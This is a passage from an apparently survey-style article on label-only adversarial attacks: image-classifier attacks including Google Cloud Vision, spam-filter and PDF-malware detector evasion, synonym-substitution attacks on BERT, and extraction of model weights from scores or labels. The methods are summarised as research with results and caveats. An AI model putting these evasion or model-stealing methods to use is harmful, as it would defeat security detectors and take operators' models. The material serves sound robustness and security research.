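| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The gap between the top three rows and the bottom two probably overstates the advantage of flipping signs. In 2019, the l-infinity version of HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.057 on a ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 12.7% after 10,000. The 12.7% may come from a version that minimises the l2 norm. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between RayS and ADBA-md.

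### Why sign flipping works, and a better place to start

In a linear model, flipping the sign of one component of the search direction shortens the distance to the decision boundary exactly when the old sign was wrong. Liu and colleagues extended this argument to neural networks to explain why the directions found by attacks like RayS approach the sign of the white-box gradient. By their bound, choosing sign patterns at random could take about 15 trillion tries for a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of just 0.1 to the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image.

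For the block search, they proved that the agreement between the final direction d\* and the signs of the true gradient ∇L satisfies

sign(∇L) · d\* ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) · (1 − ϖ)

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, G is an upper limit on the size of any one component, and ϖ is the sum of the relative errors from choosing the wrong blocks. The bound is useful only if ϖ is well below 1, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The bound is also weak when a few components are much larger than the rest. There is more direct evidence from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where RayS's search direction grew steadily more similar to the sign of the true gradient during the search.

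Liu and colleagues then looked for a better starting direction than +1 everywhere. Their attack, DPAttack, cuts the image into small blocks and breaks each block into frequency components, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much each component varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same variances and takes the sign of the resulting change to each pixel. These steps require no queries. On a ResNet-50, the median l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069 in these directions, compared with 0.339 in ADBA's starting direction.

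The proposed explanation for why this start works is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was strong, at 0.81 for brightness and around 0.9 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which all the tested models were most sensitive. The explanation therefore doesn't fully account for why the start clearly works on ResNet-50.

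DPAttack also changes the search. Dividing the image into equal halves, quarters and so on would break up the patches of equal sign in its starting direction, so DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit. With frequency blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 units instead of 150,528 components. The start and the search seem to depend on each other. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, the new start raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.0% with ADBA's search and to 85.5% with the new search. Against a model trained to resist attack, the new start with ADBA's search succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a start of +1 everywhere. Using the new start and the new search together gave 50.5%.

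The gains are largest when queries are scarce. These are success rates for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 200 images:

| Maximum queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version of DPAttack in the table uses about 15 queries to choose a block size. With a fixed block size that already suited the model, DPAttack succeeded on 37.0% of images within 10 queries. It also worked on commercial services. On Google Cloud Vision, with the same limit, it succeeded on every test image and used 19 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 53%.

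DPAttack has a smaller advantage over RayS when the model has been robustly trained. With 1,000 queries against a robust CIFAR-10 model, the same version of DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images and RayS on 20.5%.

### Reaching a chosen label

A targeted attack has to find a direction that leads to the target class, and many directions don't. *GuidedRay* starts from an image of the target class, subtracts the original image, and keeps only the sign of each difference, which gives a direction RayS can use. This direction may miss the target class because it ignores the sizes of the differences. In tests on ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions based on images of other classes.

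GuidedRay therefore tries many variants of the target image, made by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or by adding noise, and uses one query to test each resulting direction. Once a query returns the target label, the attack switches to the block search of RayS. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of 200 similar directions contained at least one that worked 73% of the time, compared with 98% for a more varied set.

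With 5,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The best competing attack, Bounce, succeeded on 69.5% and RayS on 38.9%. On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay succeeded on 30.4% of images and Bounce on 26.1%.

On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.2, or 51 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attacks work with invisible changes. GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4% when it started with 30 images of the target class instead of one. Against two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack, its success rate was only 5.7%.

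### What a surrogate adds

All of these attacks use only the target's labels. An attacker who also has a surrogate model can compute exact gradients on it. The simplest way to use these gradients is a transfer attack, in which the attacker creates an adversarial example on the surrogate and sends it to the target without querying the target first. This works if the two models make similar mistakes.

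The attacker may be able to download a suitable surrogate. Training one on the target's labels requires queries at the start, but the attacker can then reuse the surrogate for any number of attacks.

Suppose training on labels from the running example has produced a surrogate with the logit 0.5a + 0.9b − 1. Its gradient is about 8 degrees away from the target's. The nearest point to (3, 2) on the surrogate's boundary is (1.92, 0.05), but the target's logit there is still 0.19 and its label is "positive", so the transfer attack fails. If the attacker continues in the same direction, the target's label changes at a distance of 2.42, just 1% more than the minimum. The surrogate's direction is therefore good, and a binary search can correct its distance with a few labels.

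*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks without access to the weights, tested when adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. They transferred fairly well between models of the same family, such as a small and a large ResNet. Between families, similarity of design predicted transfer poorly. For example, adversarial examples transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, despite their different designs.

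Attacks transferred very poorly between ordinary models and models trained to resist attack, and targeted attacks transferred much less reliably than untargeted ones. Extra computation can make transfer attacks less effective, because the attacker gets no feedback from the target. Several attacks that use momentum did best with 10 steps on the surrogate and got worse with more.

A surrogate can also guide a label-only search, as in PARS-OPT, Xu and colleagues' extension of ARS-OPT. For the current direction v, the attack finds the surrogate's boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there with respect to v, holding the distance fixed. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, and computing it uses no queries to the target. The attack then measures how the target's boundary distance changes along the surrogate's gradient and weights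 that gradient accordingly in its estimate of the target's gradient. Random test directions supply the rest of the estimate.

The results depend on the surrogate and on the goal. These are mean l2 distances for attacks on the Swin Transformer:

| Surrogates | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.91 | 7.21 | 38.85 | 6.96 |
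| ResNet-50 | 29.26 | 5.01 | 38.01 | 7.29 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 12.73 | 3.23 | 36.53 | 6.90 |

ConViT is a transformer, like the target, and adding it more than halved the untargeted distance after 2,000 queries. The surrogates made almost no difference to targeted attacks, and they made the final results slightly worse on both Swin and Inception-v4 when the search used the smaller space of 9,408 dimensions. This fits with targeted attacks transferring poorly between models, since a surrogate's region for a given class may lie in a different direction from the target's.

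Researchers usually choose surrogates that learned the same task from the same public data as the target, which someone attacking a private system may not be able to do. Surrogates can still help when the overlap is incomplete. Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates. After 10,000 queries, 78.8% of untargeted attacks were within an l2 distance of √(0.001d), or about 12.3 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 30.7% without surrogates.

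### How much the missing scores cost now

*BlackboxBench* comes closest to a direct comparison. It runs 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks on the same models and images. In untargeted l-infinity attacks on a ResNet-50, almost all the score-based attacks reached high success rates, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries. RayS did much better than those two. But when Zheng and colleagues varied the number of queries, they plotted success rates for the score-based attacks and perturbation sizes for the label-only ones, so the curves can't show how many extra queries an attacker without scores needs.

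The best alternative is to match results from separate experiments that used the same kind of model, norm, size limit and goal. Three pairs are available for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Task | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l-infinity limit of 0.05 | Square Attack: 100% success, 73 queries on average | DPAttack: 100% success, 180 queries on average |
| Untargeted, l2 limit of 1, 10,000 queries | GSBA^K: 76.8% success | CGBA: more than half |
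| Targeted, l2 limit of 4, 20,000 queries | GSBA^K: 92.2% success | CGBA-H: about half |

The label-only rates in the last two rows follow from median distances. CGBA's median after 10,000 queries was 0.88, so more than half of its attacks had met the limit of 1. CGBA-H's median was 4.03, just above the limit of 4.

For untargeted l-infinity attacks, the gap between label-only and score-based attacks has become small. Liu and colleagues measured averages of 522 queries for RayS, 249 for ADBA and 180 for DPAttack. RayS therefore needed about seven times as many queries as Square Attack, and DPAttack about two and a half times as many. The exact ratio is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1,244 queries for RayS on another ResNet-50 with the same limit. A difference of two and a half times between experiments could come entirely from the choice of images and model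 weights. Most images are also easier to attack than the averages suggest, since DPAttack's median was only 39 queries and a minority of difficult images raised its mean.

Scores still make a large difference to targeted attacks. With an l2 limit of 4, the better score-based attack succeeded almost twice as often as the label-only one. No recent pair of results allows the same comparison for targeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, because the 2018 comparison used a limit of 0.05 and GuidedRay used 0.2.

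## When the input is discrete: spam, malware and text

Attacks on images repeatedly query points between two known inputs. The point halfway between two photographs is another image that the classifier will label, but two emails have no midpoint in the same sense, because a word is either in a message or not.

An attacker can still turn one email into another word by word, and use binary search on that sequence to find a change that flips the label. But if the emails differ in 20 words, there are about a million possible mixtures of the two, and any one order of changes passes through only 21 of them. The search finds a flip in that order, but gives little idea of how few changes might be enough in a better order. HopSkipJump's tiny probes around a boundary point have no equivalent in text, since the smallest possible change replaces a whole word or character. Many of the mixtures are also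 useless to the attacker, because the sentence is nonsense or the program no longer runs.

### Evading a linear spam filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends messages to a test account and sees which ones the filter blocks. The filter is linear, like the running example, but its inputs are yes-or-no features, most of which record whether a particular word occurs in the message. The spammer has an ideal message, the one that would sell the most, and each change to it makes it less effective. If every change is equally costly, the cost of a message x is

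a(x) = Σ |x_i − x_i\*|

where x\* is the ideal message and each x_i is 0 or 1. This is just the number of features that differ. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts.

The search starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts. It lists the changes that separate this message from the ideal one and tries two kinds of move: undoing one change, or undoing two changes and making a different one. It keeps a move if the filter still accepts the message. Each successful move reduces the number of changes by one, and the search stops when no move works.

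Suppose the ideal message has a logit of 2.4, and seven possible changes, A to G, would lower it by 1.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The spammer doesn't know these numbers. With most of the failed moves left out, the search might go like this:

| Changes to the ideal message | Drop in logit (hidden) | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F, G | 2.8 | "negative" | start |
| C, D, E, F | 2.6 | "negative" | keep |
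| C, D, E | 2.1 | "positive" | reject |
| A, C, D | 3.0 | "negative" | keep |
| A, C | 2.3 | "positive" | reject |
| A, B | 2.5 | "negative" | keep |

Here the search finds the true minimum of two changes. Lowd and Meek proved that, in general, it ends with at most twice the minimum. Let R be the drop in the logit that the spammer needs, and let m be the smallest number of changes that achieves it. Suppose the search has reached a message with more than 2m changes. The m changes in the minimal message lower the logit by at least R in total, so the best of them lowers it by at least R/m. In the spammer's current message, undoing any single change brings back the spam label, so any 2m of its changes together lower the logit by less than R. If the spammer sorts those 2m changes into pairs, at least one pair lowers the logit by less than R/m. Replacing that pair with the best change from the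 minimal message keeps the label and leaves one fewer change, so the search can continue. The full proof also covers messages that have some changes in common.

The factor of two arises because the features are yes-or-no. If they were continuous, line searches along one feature at a time would bring the spammer as close to the minimum as desired. With yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A word with a tiny weight can change the label only if some combination of the other words brings the logit almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a classic hard problem. The search avoids this difficulty because a spammer can ignore words that never affect the label.

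The guarantee depends on the filter being linear. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that accepts only two messages. A spammer who knows the one further from the intended spam can find the closer one only by luck or by trying exponentially many combinations.

They tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. Half of the runs ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median message needed between 10 and 34 changes. When the spammer could use 1,000 common words, the median number of queries was 25,000 for one filter and 10,000 for the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a single feature that flipped the label (16.3% for one filter and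 27.6% for the other).

### Counting changes to a malicious file

A spammer can predict which words a change will add or remove. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) assumes an attacker with less control, who has a malicious PDF file and a tool that changes it at random. The detector returns only "accept" or "reject". Random changes often break the file, so the attacker also runs a tester, a sandbox that opens the file and checks whether it still behaves maliciously. The attacker wants a file that passes the detector and still behaves maliciously in the tester.

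Two yes-or-no answers can't show which of several rejected files is closest to success. Dang and colleagues therefore apply a long random sequence of changes to a file and count the changes made before the file stops being malicious (m) and before the detector accepts it (r). The score is m − r. These counts resemble the boundary distance g(v), with a random sequence of changes in place of a direction. One file in their tests had m = 42 and r = 60, for a score of −18. A sequence with m = 45 and r = 50 would score −5 and look more promising. If r is smaller than m, the attack has succeeded, because the detector accepts the file while it is still malicious.

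The attack, EvadeHC, uses hill climbing to increase this score. In each round it tries 20 random sequences and keeps the five with the highest scores. For each of these, it goes three quarters of the way to the point where the file breaks, and starts the next round from there. It finds the flips by binary search, which assumes that an answer doesn't flip back once it has flipped. If that assumption fails for a sequence, its count may be wrong, but the other sequences are unaffected.

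EvadeHC succeeded on all 500 files in the test set against two research detectors, PDFRATE and Hidost. Against PDFRATE, most files took at most 494 queries to the detector, and the hardest took 786. Trying random sequences without the score took about 1,500 queries for most files. Most files also needed up to 1,237 runs of the tester, at about 45 seconds each, although the attacker can do these privately and in parallel.

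Dang and colleagues also compared EvadeHC with an earlier attack that used the detector's confidence scores. Its developers had suggested that hiding the scores would be enough to stop it. To make evasion harder, Dang and colleagues lowered the detectors' thresholds and allowed 2,500 detector queries per file. With the strictest settings, EvadeHC evaded PDFRATE for 35% of files and Hidost for 62%, compared with 26% and 50% for the score-based attack. These results don't show that labels are more useful than scores, because EvadeHC also used the tester's answers to guide its search, whereas the other attack relied mainly on the detector's score. Dang and colleagues had also switched off a feature that let the score-based attack reuse successful changes from one file on another. But the results do show that hiding the score was not enough to protect these two detectors.

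Label-only access is a realistic assumption for malware. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) studies 11 real antivirus products through interfaces that return only "malicious" or "benign". Evading malware detectors also takes fewer queries than it used to. *REPLICANT* (2026), which attacks Android malware detectors without access to their internals, evaded detection for 78.8% of malware within twenty queries. Most attacks in this area optimise each file separately, but *REPLICANT* chooses changes with a policy learned in advance, and the twenty queries don't account for that training.

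### Restoring words in a sentence

Score-based attacks on text usually begin by ranking words by importance. TextFooler, a standard example, deletes one word at a time, records how far the confidence score falls, and replaces the most important words with synonyms. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that this ranking fails when the attacker sees only labels, because deleting one word rarely flips the label.

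Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solved this by starting with a heavily altered text, much as the Boundary Attack starts with a wrongly labelled image. Their attack has three stages:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the words.
2. It puts original words back for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text's meaning closest to the original.
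3. It improves the remaining substitutes with a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies a population of altered texts and favours those closest in meaning to the original.

A separate language model measures how similar the altered text is in meaning to the original, so the attacker needs only labels from the target classifier. In one successful attack, changing "Highly watchable stuff" to "Exceedingly watchable stuff" made the classifier label a positive film review as negative.

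The target in that example was BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. On longer film reviews from IMDB, the attack's first stage altered 20.1% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%. BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 1.1% under this attack and to 13.6% under TextFooler, which also changed about twice as many words. However, Maheshwary and colleagues did not report query counts, so the label-only attack may have done better only because it made more queries.

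Later attacks kept the random start but used fewer queries for the rest. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) restores as many original words as possible, then improves the remaining substitutes without testing every synonym. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that restoring words one at a time is too greedy, because the attack never reconsiders a position once it has settled it. Their attack keeps proposing new synonyms at random among the altered positions. Before querying the classifier with a proposal, it estimates the chance of success from the text's quality and from how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far. As in EvadeHC, a running count of flips replaces the missing score.

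Guo and colleagues gave score-based and label-only attacks the same number of queries, including those for the random start. These are their results against BERT, for single sentences from film reviews and for whole IMDB reviews, which average 215 words:

| Texts and query limit | TextFooler: success | Label-only: success | TextFooler: words changed | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, 50 queries | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
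| Sentences, 150 queries | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

All the label-only attacks in the experiment have the same success rate because they use the same random start, which determines whether the attack succeeds in flipping the label. The later steps only reduce how much the text is changed. With 150 queries on single sentences, the 2020 attack still changed 24.1% of the words, HQA-Attack 14.4% and LBA 12.1%.

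TextFooler's low success rates come partly from the query limits. Guo and colleagues set the limits around the number of queries TextFooler typically needs, which is 110 for the short sentences, so a limit of 50 stops most of its attacks early. Against a simpler network on the same sentences, TextFooler reached 96.1% with 150 queries, close to the 98.1% of the label-only attacks.

### How much of the text may change

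A success rate of over 90% is less impressive if the altered text has changed meaning. One of LBA's changes to a restaurant review turned "top notch" service into "top buttocks". Ten volunteers who read texts altered by LBA agreed with the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the short sentences. In many of the remaining cases, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

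Success rates fall steeply when the attacker may change only a few words. Zhu and colleagues limited each attack to 100 queries and changes to at most 10% of the words. Against BERT on the short film-review sentences, the 2020 attack succeeded 26.6% of the time, and their own attack, LimeAttack, succeeded 29.2% of the time.

LimeAttack starts from the original text, hides random sets of words, and queries the label of each version. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the label from the words that remain. The model's weights rank the words by their influence on the label, a ranking that a score-based attacker would get by deleting words and comparing scores. With 1,000 queries, this ranking gave a success rate of 39.3%, compared with 30.1% for choosing words at random.

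*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the original text, but looks for a small group of words that preserves the label when it hides others at random. It then replaces words in that group. This accounts for words that matter only in combination, which LimeAttack's linear model can't represent. With 100 queries against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of the short sentences, compared with 40.1% for LimeAttack, and changed 5.9% of the words on average. On longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded only 9.7% of the time.

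Both groups argue that starting from a heavily altered text wastes queries. Their results support this when the attacker may change only a few words, but neither group tested LBA, which starts the same way but uses far fewer queries than the older attacks.

### Whether the missing score costs more than for images

Hiding the scores probably increases the number of queries more for a linear spam filter than for an image classifier. A spammer who could see the logit could measure every word's weight with one query per word, about 1,000 for the list of common words and 23,000 for the dictionary. Making the most effective changes first would then evade the filter with the fewest changes possible. The median query counts for Lowd and Meek's label-only attack are 10 to 25 times higher than this for the common words and 5 to 11 times higher for the dictionary. For untargeted attacks on images with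 an l-infinity limit, the best label-only method needed only about two and a half times as many queries as a good score-based one. The spam ratios are probably too high, because Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of spam filtering would reduce the queries considerably.

In the available comparison on text, however, the label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler, which uses scores, with the same number of queries. This is a weakness of TextFooler's search rather than a disadvantage of having scores, because a score-based attacker could use the same random start as the label-only attacks. But the result suggests that scores are less useful for text than for images. Even with scores, the attacker has to test words and synonyms one by one, and a 20-word sentence has far fewer places to search than an image with 150,528 components.

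The evidence for text is thin because the experiments use old score-based attacks or none at all. The two that Guo and colleagues tested, TextFooler and TextBugger, date from 2020 or earlier, and Liang and colleagues compared eight label-only attacks with no score-based ones. A fair test would give a modern score-based attack the same number of queries and the same limit on changed words as the label-only attacks. The range of attacks is also narrow. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) notes that earlier label-only methods all replace individual words and target a single model. An attacker who rewrites whole sentences has many more ways to change the label while keeping the meaning, so the effect of not having scores could be quite different.

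## Recovering a model's parameters from scores and from labels

An attacker who wants to change a classifier's decision on one input needs to know the decision boundary only near that input. Copying the model requires learning the whole boundary, and an exact copy also requires the weights. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can extract it by solving equations. When it returns only labels, the attacker needs many queries to construct each equation, and researchers have only recently worked out how to do this for deep networks.

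### Equations and inequalities

Suppose an attacker knows that the logit in the running example has the form w₁a + w₂b + c, but doesn't know the three parameters. Three queries give these answers:

| Input | Score returned | Logit computed from it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.000 | "negative" |
| (1, 0) | 0.4013 | −0.400 | "negative" |
| (0, 1) | 0.4502 | −0.200 | "negative" |

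Each score gives the attacker an equation. The logit at (0, 0) is c, so c = −1. At (1, 0) it is w₁ + c, so w₁ = 0.6, and at (0, 1) it is w₂ + c, so w₂ = 0.8. The attacker now has the complete model, although coarser rounding of the scores would make the equations less exact.

Each label gives the attacker only an inequality. The three "negative" answers mean that c, w₁ + c and w₂ + c are not above zero, but 0.1a + 0.1b − 3 and infinitely many other models also satisfy those inequalities. To get an equation, the attacker has to find a point where the label changes, because the logit there must be zero.

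The labels at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are "positive", so a binary search between 0 and 4 along each axis will find a crossing. Twelve labels per search narrow each crossing to an interval about 0.001 wide, at a = 1.667 and b = 1.25. The attacker then has two equations:

1.667w₁ + c = 0 and 1.25w₂ + c = 0

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Every multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) solves them, and the "negative" label at (0, 0) rules out only the negative multiples. Doubling the true parameters would raise the probability at (3, 2) from 0.917 to 0.992, and dividing them by ten would lower it to 0.560, but neither change would alter the label of any input.

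The labels gave the parameters, apart from their scale, to about the same precision as the scores did, but took 27 queries instead of three. Each further decimal digit of precision would take three or four more labels per crossing, while an attacker with scores needs no extra queries if the service returns enough digits.

### Logistic regression and retraining

The running example is a logistic regression, a linear model whose logit passes through the logistic function. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) solved the same equations for models with more inputs. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, so d + 1 scores are enough if no equation is a combination of the others. For models trained on various public data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every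 tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹.

The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. At Google's 2016 prices, copying one of these models would have cost less than ten cents. Anyone who needed more than d + 1 predictions could have saved money by extracting the model first.

A model with several classes returns several probabilities per query, and each gives the attacker an equation in the model's parameters. The equations are nonlinear, but the attacker can solve them by training a copy to reproduce the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues copied five-class linear models with 530 parameters using 530 queries. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

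Decision trees need a different method, because their scores don't vary smoothly with the input. A tree sorts inputs through a series of tests into a limited number of leaves, each with a label and a score. The score can identify the leaf. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a different score, Tramèr and colleagues worked out which tests led to each leaf. They made an exact copy of a 26-leaf tree on the prediction service BigML with 1,150 queries. Labels identify leaves much less reliably, since many leaves share the same label, and the paper does not test whether labels alone are enough to copy a tree.

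For linear models, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much harder it is to recover the parameters when the scores are hidden. Lowd and Meek's line searches, which find crossings as in the running example, needed about 2,050 labels on average and 5,650 at most, or 50 per parameter. With 50 labels, a binary search can locate a crossing to about 15 digits, which is more precision than most attackers need.

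Adaptive retraining needs fewer queries but does not recover the exact parameters. The attacker queries some random inputs and trains a copy of the model on the labels. The attacker then queries inputs near the copy's decision boundary, where the labels are hardest to predict, and retrains the copy on all the answers. HopSkipJump also concentrates its queries where labels are hardest to predict. After several rounds and an average of 827 labels, the copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs.

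Adaptive retraining did better than line searches when the attacker could make few queries, but line searches did better once the attacker had enough queries to run one in every dimension. Retraining also worked when the service itself converted categories, such as a person's occupation, into numbers. Line searches fail in that case because the attacker can't change a category by a small amount.

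For multiclass linear models and small neural networks, label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving. These results date from 2016 and come from small models. A copy that agrees with the target 99% of the time may still have different weights.

### How a neuron's switch shows up

Cryptographers have pursued the stricter goal of recovering the weights themselves. Their main target is the ReLU network, which consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. If the result is above zero, the neuron is on and passes the result to the next layer. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear.

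Suppose the running example gains one such neuron:

logit = 0.6a + 0.8b − 1 + max(0, a − 1)

The neuron switches on when a rises above 1. Increasing a with b held at zero gives these answers:

| Input | Logit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.0 | "negative" |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.7 | "negative" |
| (1, 0) | −0.4 | "negative" |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.4 | "positive" |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | "positive" |

The logit rises by 0.3 per step until a = 1 and by 0.8 per step afterwards, so an attacker who sees logits can tell where the neuron switches. At that point, the full gradient changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 0.8). The difference, (1, 0), is the neuron's weight vector multiplied by its effect on the logit. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used such points to attack deep networks, and researchers later extended the attack to larger networks.

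The label does not change when a neuron switches at a = 1. It changes at a = 1.25, where no neuron switches. Carlini and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in label-only extraction, because the label is almost always the same on both sides of a switch.

Their solution is to follow the decision boundary. In the example, the boundary is the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 1 while the neuron is off and the line 1.6a + 0.8b = 2 while it is on. The boundary bends at (1, 0.5), where the two lines meet. An attacker can detect the bend by using binary searches to find points where the label changes. A straight line through two such points, (0, 1.25) and (0.5, 0.875), would pass through (1.5, 0.125). At a = 1.5, however, the label changes at b = −0.5, so the boundary must bend between a = 0.5 and a = 1.5. One more point, (2, −1.5), determines the second line, and the attacker can then locate the bend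 by calculating where the two lines intersect.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, point out that some bends in the boundary don't come from neurons. The boundary can also bend where it begins to separate a different pair of classes, and measurement errors can look like a bend. A neuron with no effect on the boundary leaves no bend, so a label-only attacker can't recover its weights.

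### From bends to weights

After collecting many bends, the attacker works through the network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input:

1. The attacker groups the bends that come from the same neuron.
2. Each group gives a neuron's weights and bias, up to a common factor that may be negative.
3. The attacker determines the sign of that factor.

With a layer recovered, the attacker can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the next layer.

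The second step needs more than one bend. The bend at (1, 0.5) shows that the neuron's switching line passes through that point, but not which direction the line runs. The attacker can't find that direction by subtracting the two gradients, because labels reveal only the gradients' directions, not their lengths. A second bend from the same neuron, on another stretch of the boundary, would show that the line is a = 1.

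A first-layer neuron in a network with d inputs switches on or off along a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. Each bend in the decision boundary reveals a piece of that surface with d − 2 dimensions. Biswas and colleagues prove that for three or more inputs, two pieces with different orientations determine the direction of the neuron's weights. Deeper neurons often need more bends, because some of the neurons that feed them are off at any given bend and the weights on those connections have no effect there.

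The switching surface doesn't show which side the neuron is active on. A neuron that outputs a − 1 when a > 1 and one that outputs 1 − a when a < 1 both switch at a = 1. The choice of side, or sign, makes no difference in the small example, because max(0, a − 1) equals (a − 1) + max(0, 1 − a) and the linear part of the formula can absorb the extra a − 1. But the next layer of a deep network receives only the neurons' outputs, so a wrong sign generally ruins the recovery of all later layers. An earlier label-only attack tried every combination of signs, of which a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, and got no further than networks with four neurons.

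Carlini and colleagues avoid this search by walking along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend. On the side where the neuron is on, its output changes with every step, so some neuron in a later layer tends to switch sooner. The side with the shorter walk to such a switch gets one vote for being the "on" side. A single vote is unreliable because other neurons change too, so the method needs many bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, put the number at about 100 for a first-layer neuron and 1,000 for a deeper one.

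### The network with 935,370 parameters

Carlini and colleagues reported at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2025 that they had used this method to extract a network they had trained on CIFAR-10, with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They gave the first label-only algorithm whose number of queries and running time are both polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

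The experiments on trained networks used more than labels, however. Ito and colleagues note that the test of the sign step was a white-box implementation, which calculated the boundary's exact direction and read the neurons' states to see when they switched. Biswas and colleagues, who built on the published code, list where it reads information that a label-only attacker wouldn't have:

| Step | Information read from the target |
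|---|---|
| Finding the boundary | Gap between the logits |
| Measuring its direction | Exact gradients |
| Grouping the bends | Outputs of hidden neurons |
| Starting on a deeper layer | True weights of the earlier layers |
| Scaling and checking recovered weights | True weights of the neuron |
| Walking to find the sign | True weights and biases |

The code also contains slower alternatives to these shortcuts for measuring the direction and grouping the bends. But when Biswas and colleagues switched off access to the logit gap in a test on a small network, the number of neurons with an accepted weight direction fell from 142 of 256 to 24.

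The reported running time also excludes the time needed to group bends. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original explanation that comparing a million bends in pairs would take weeks.

Carlini and colleagues later added a label-only demonstration on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. According to Ito and colleagues, this network was artificial, with weight vectors at right angles to one another and each neuron on for about half of the inputs. These properties make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that the geometry works when the measurements are exact, but it gives little indication of how much effort a real attack would take.

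### Neurons that almost never switch

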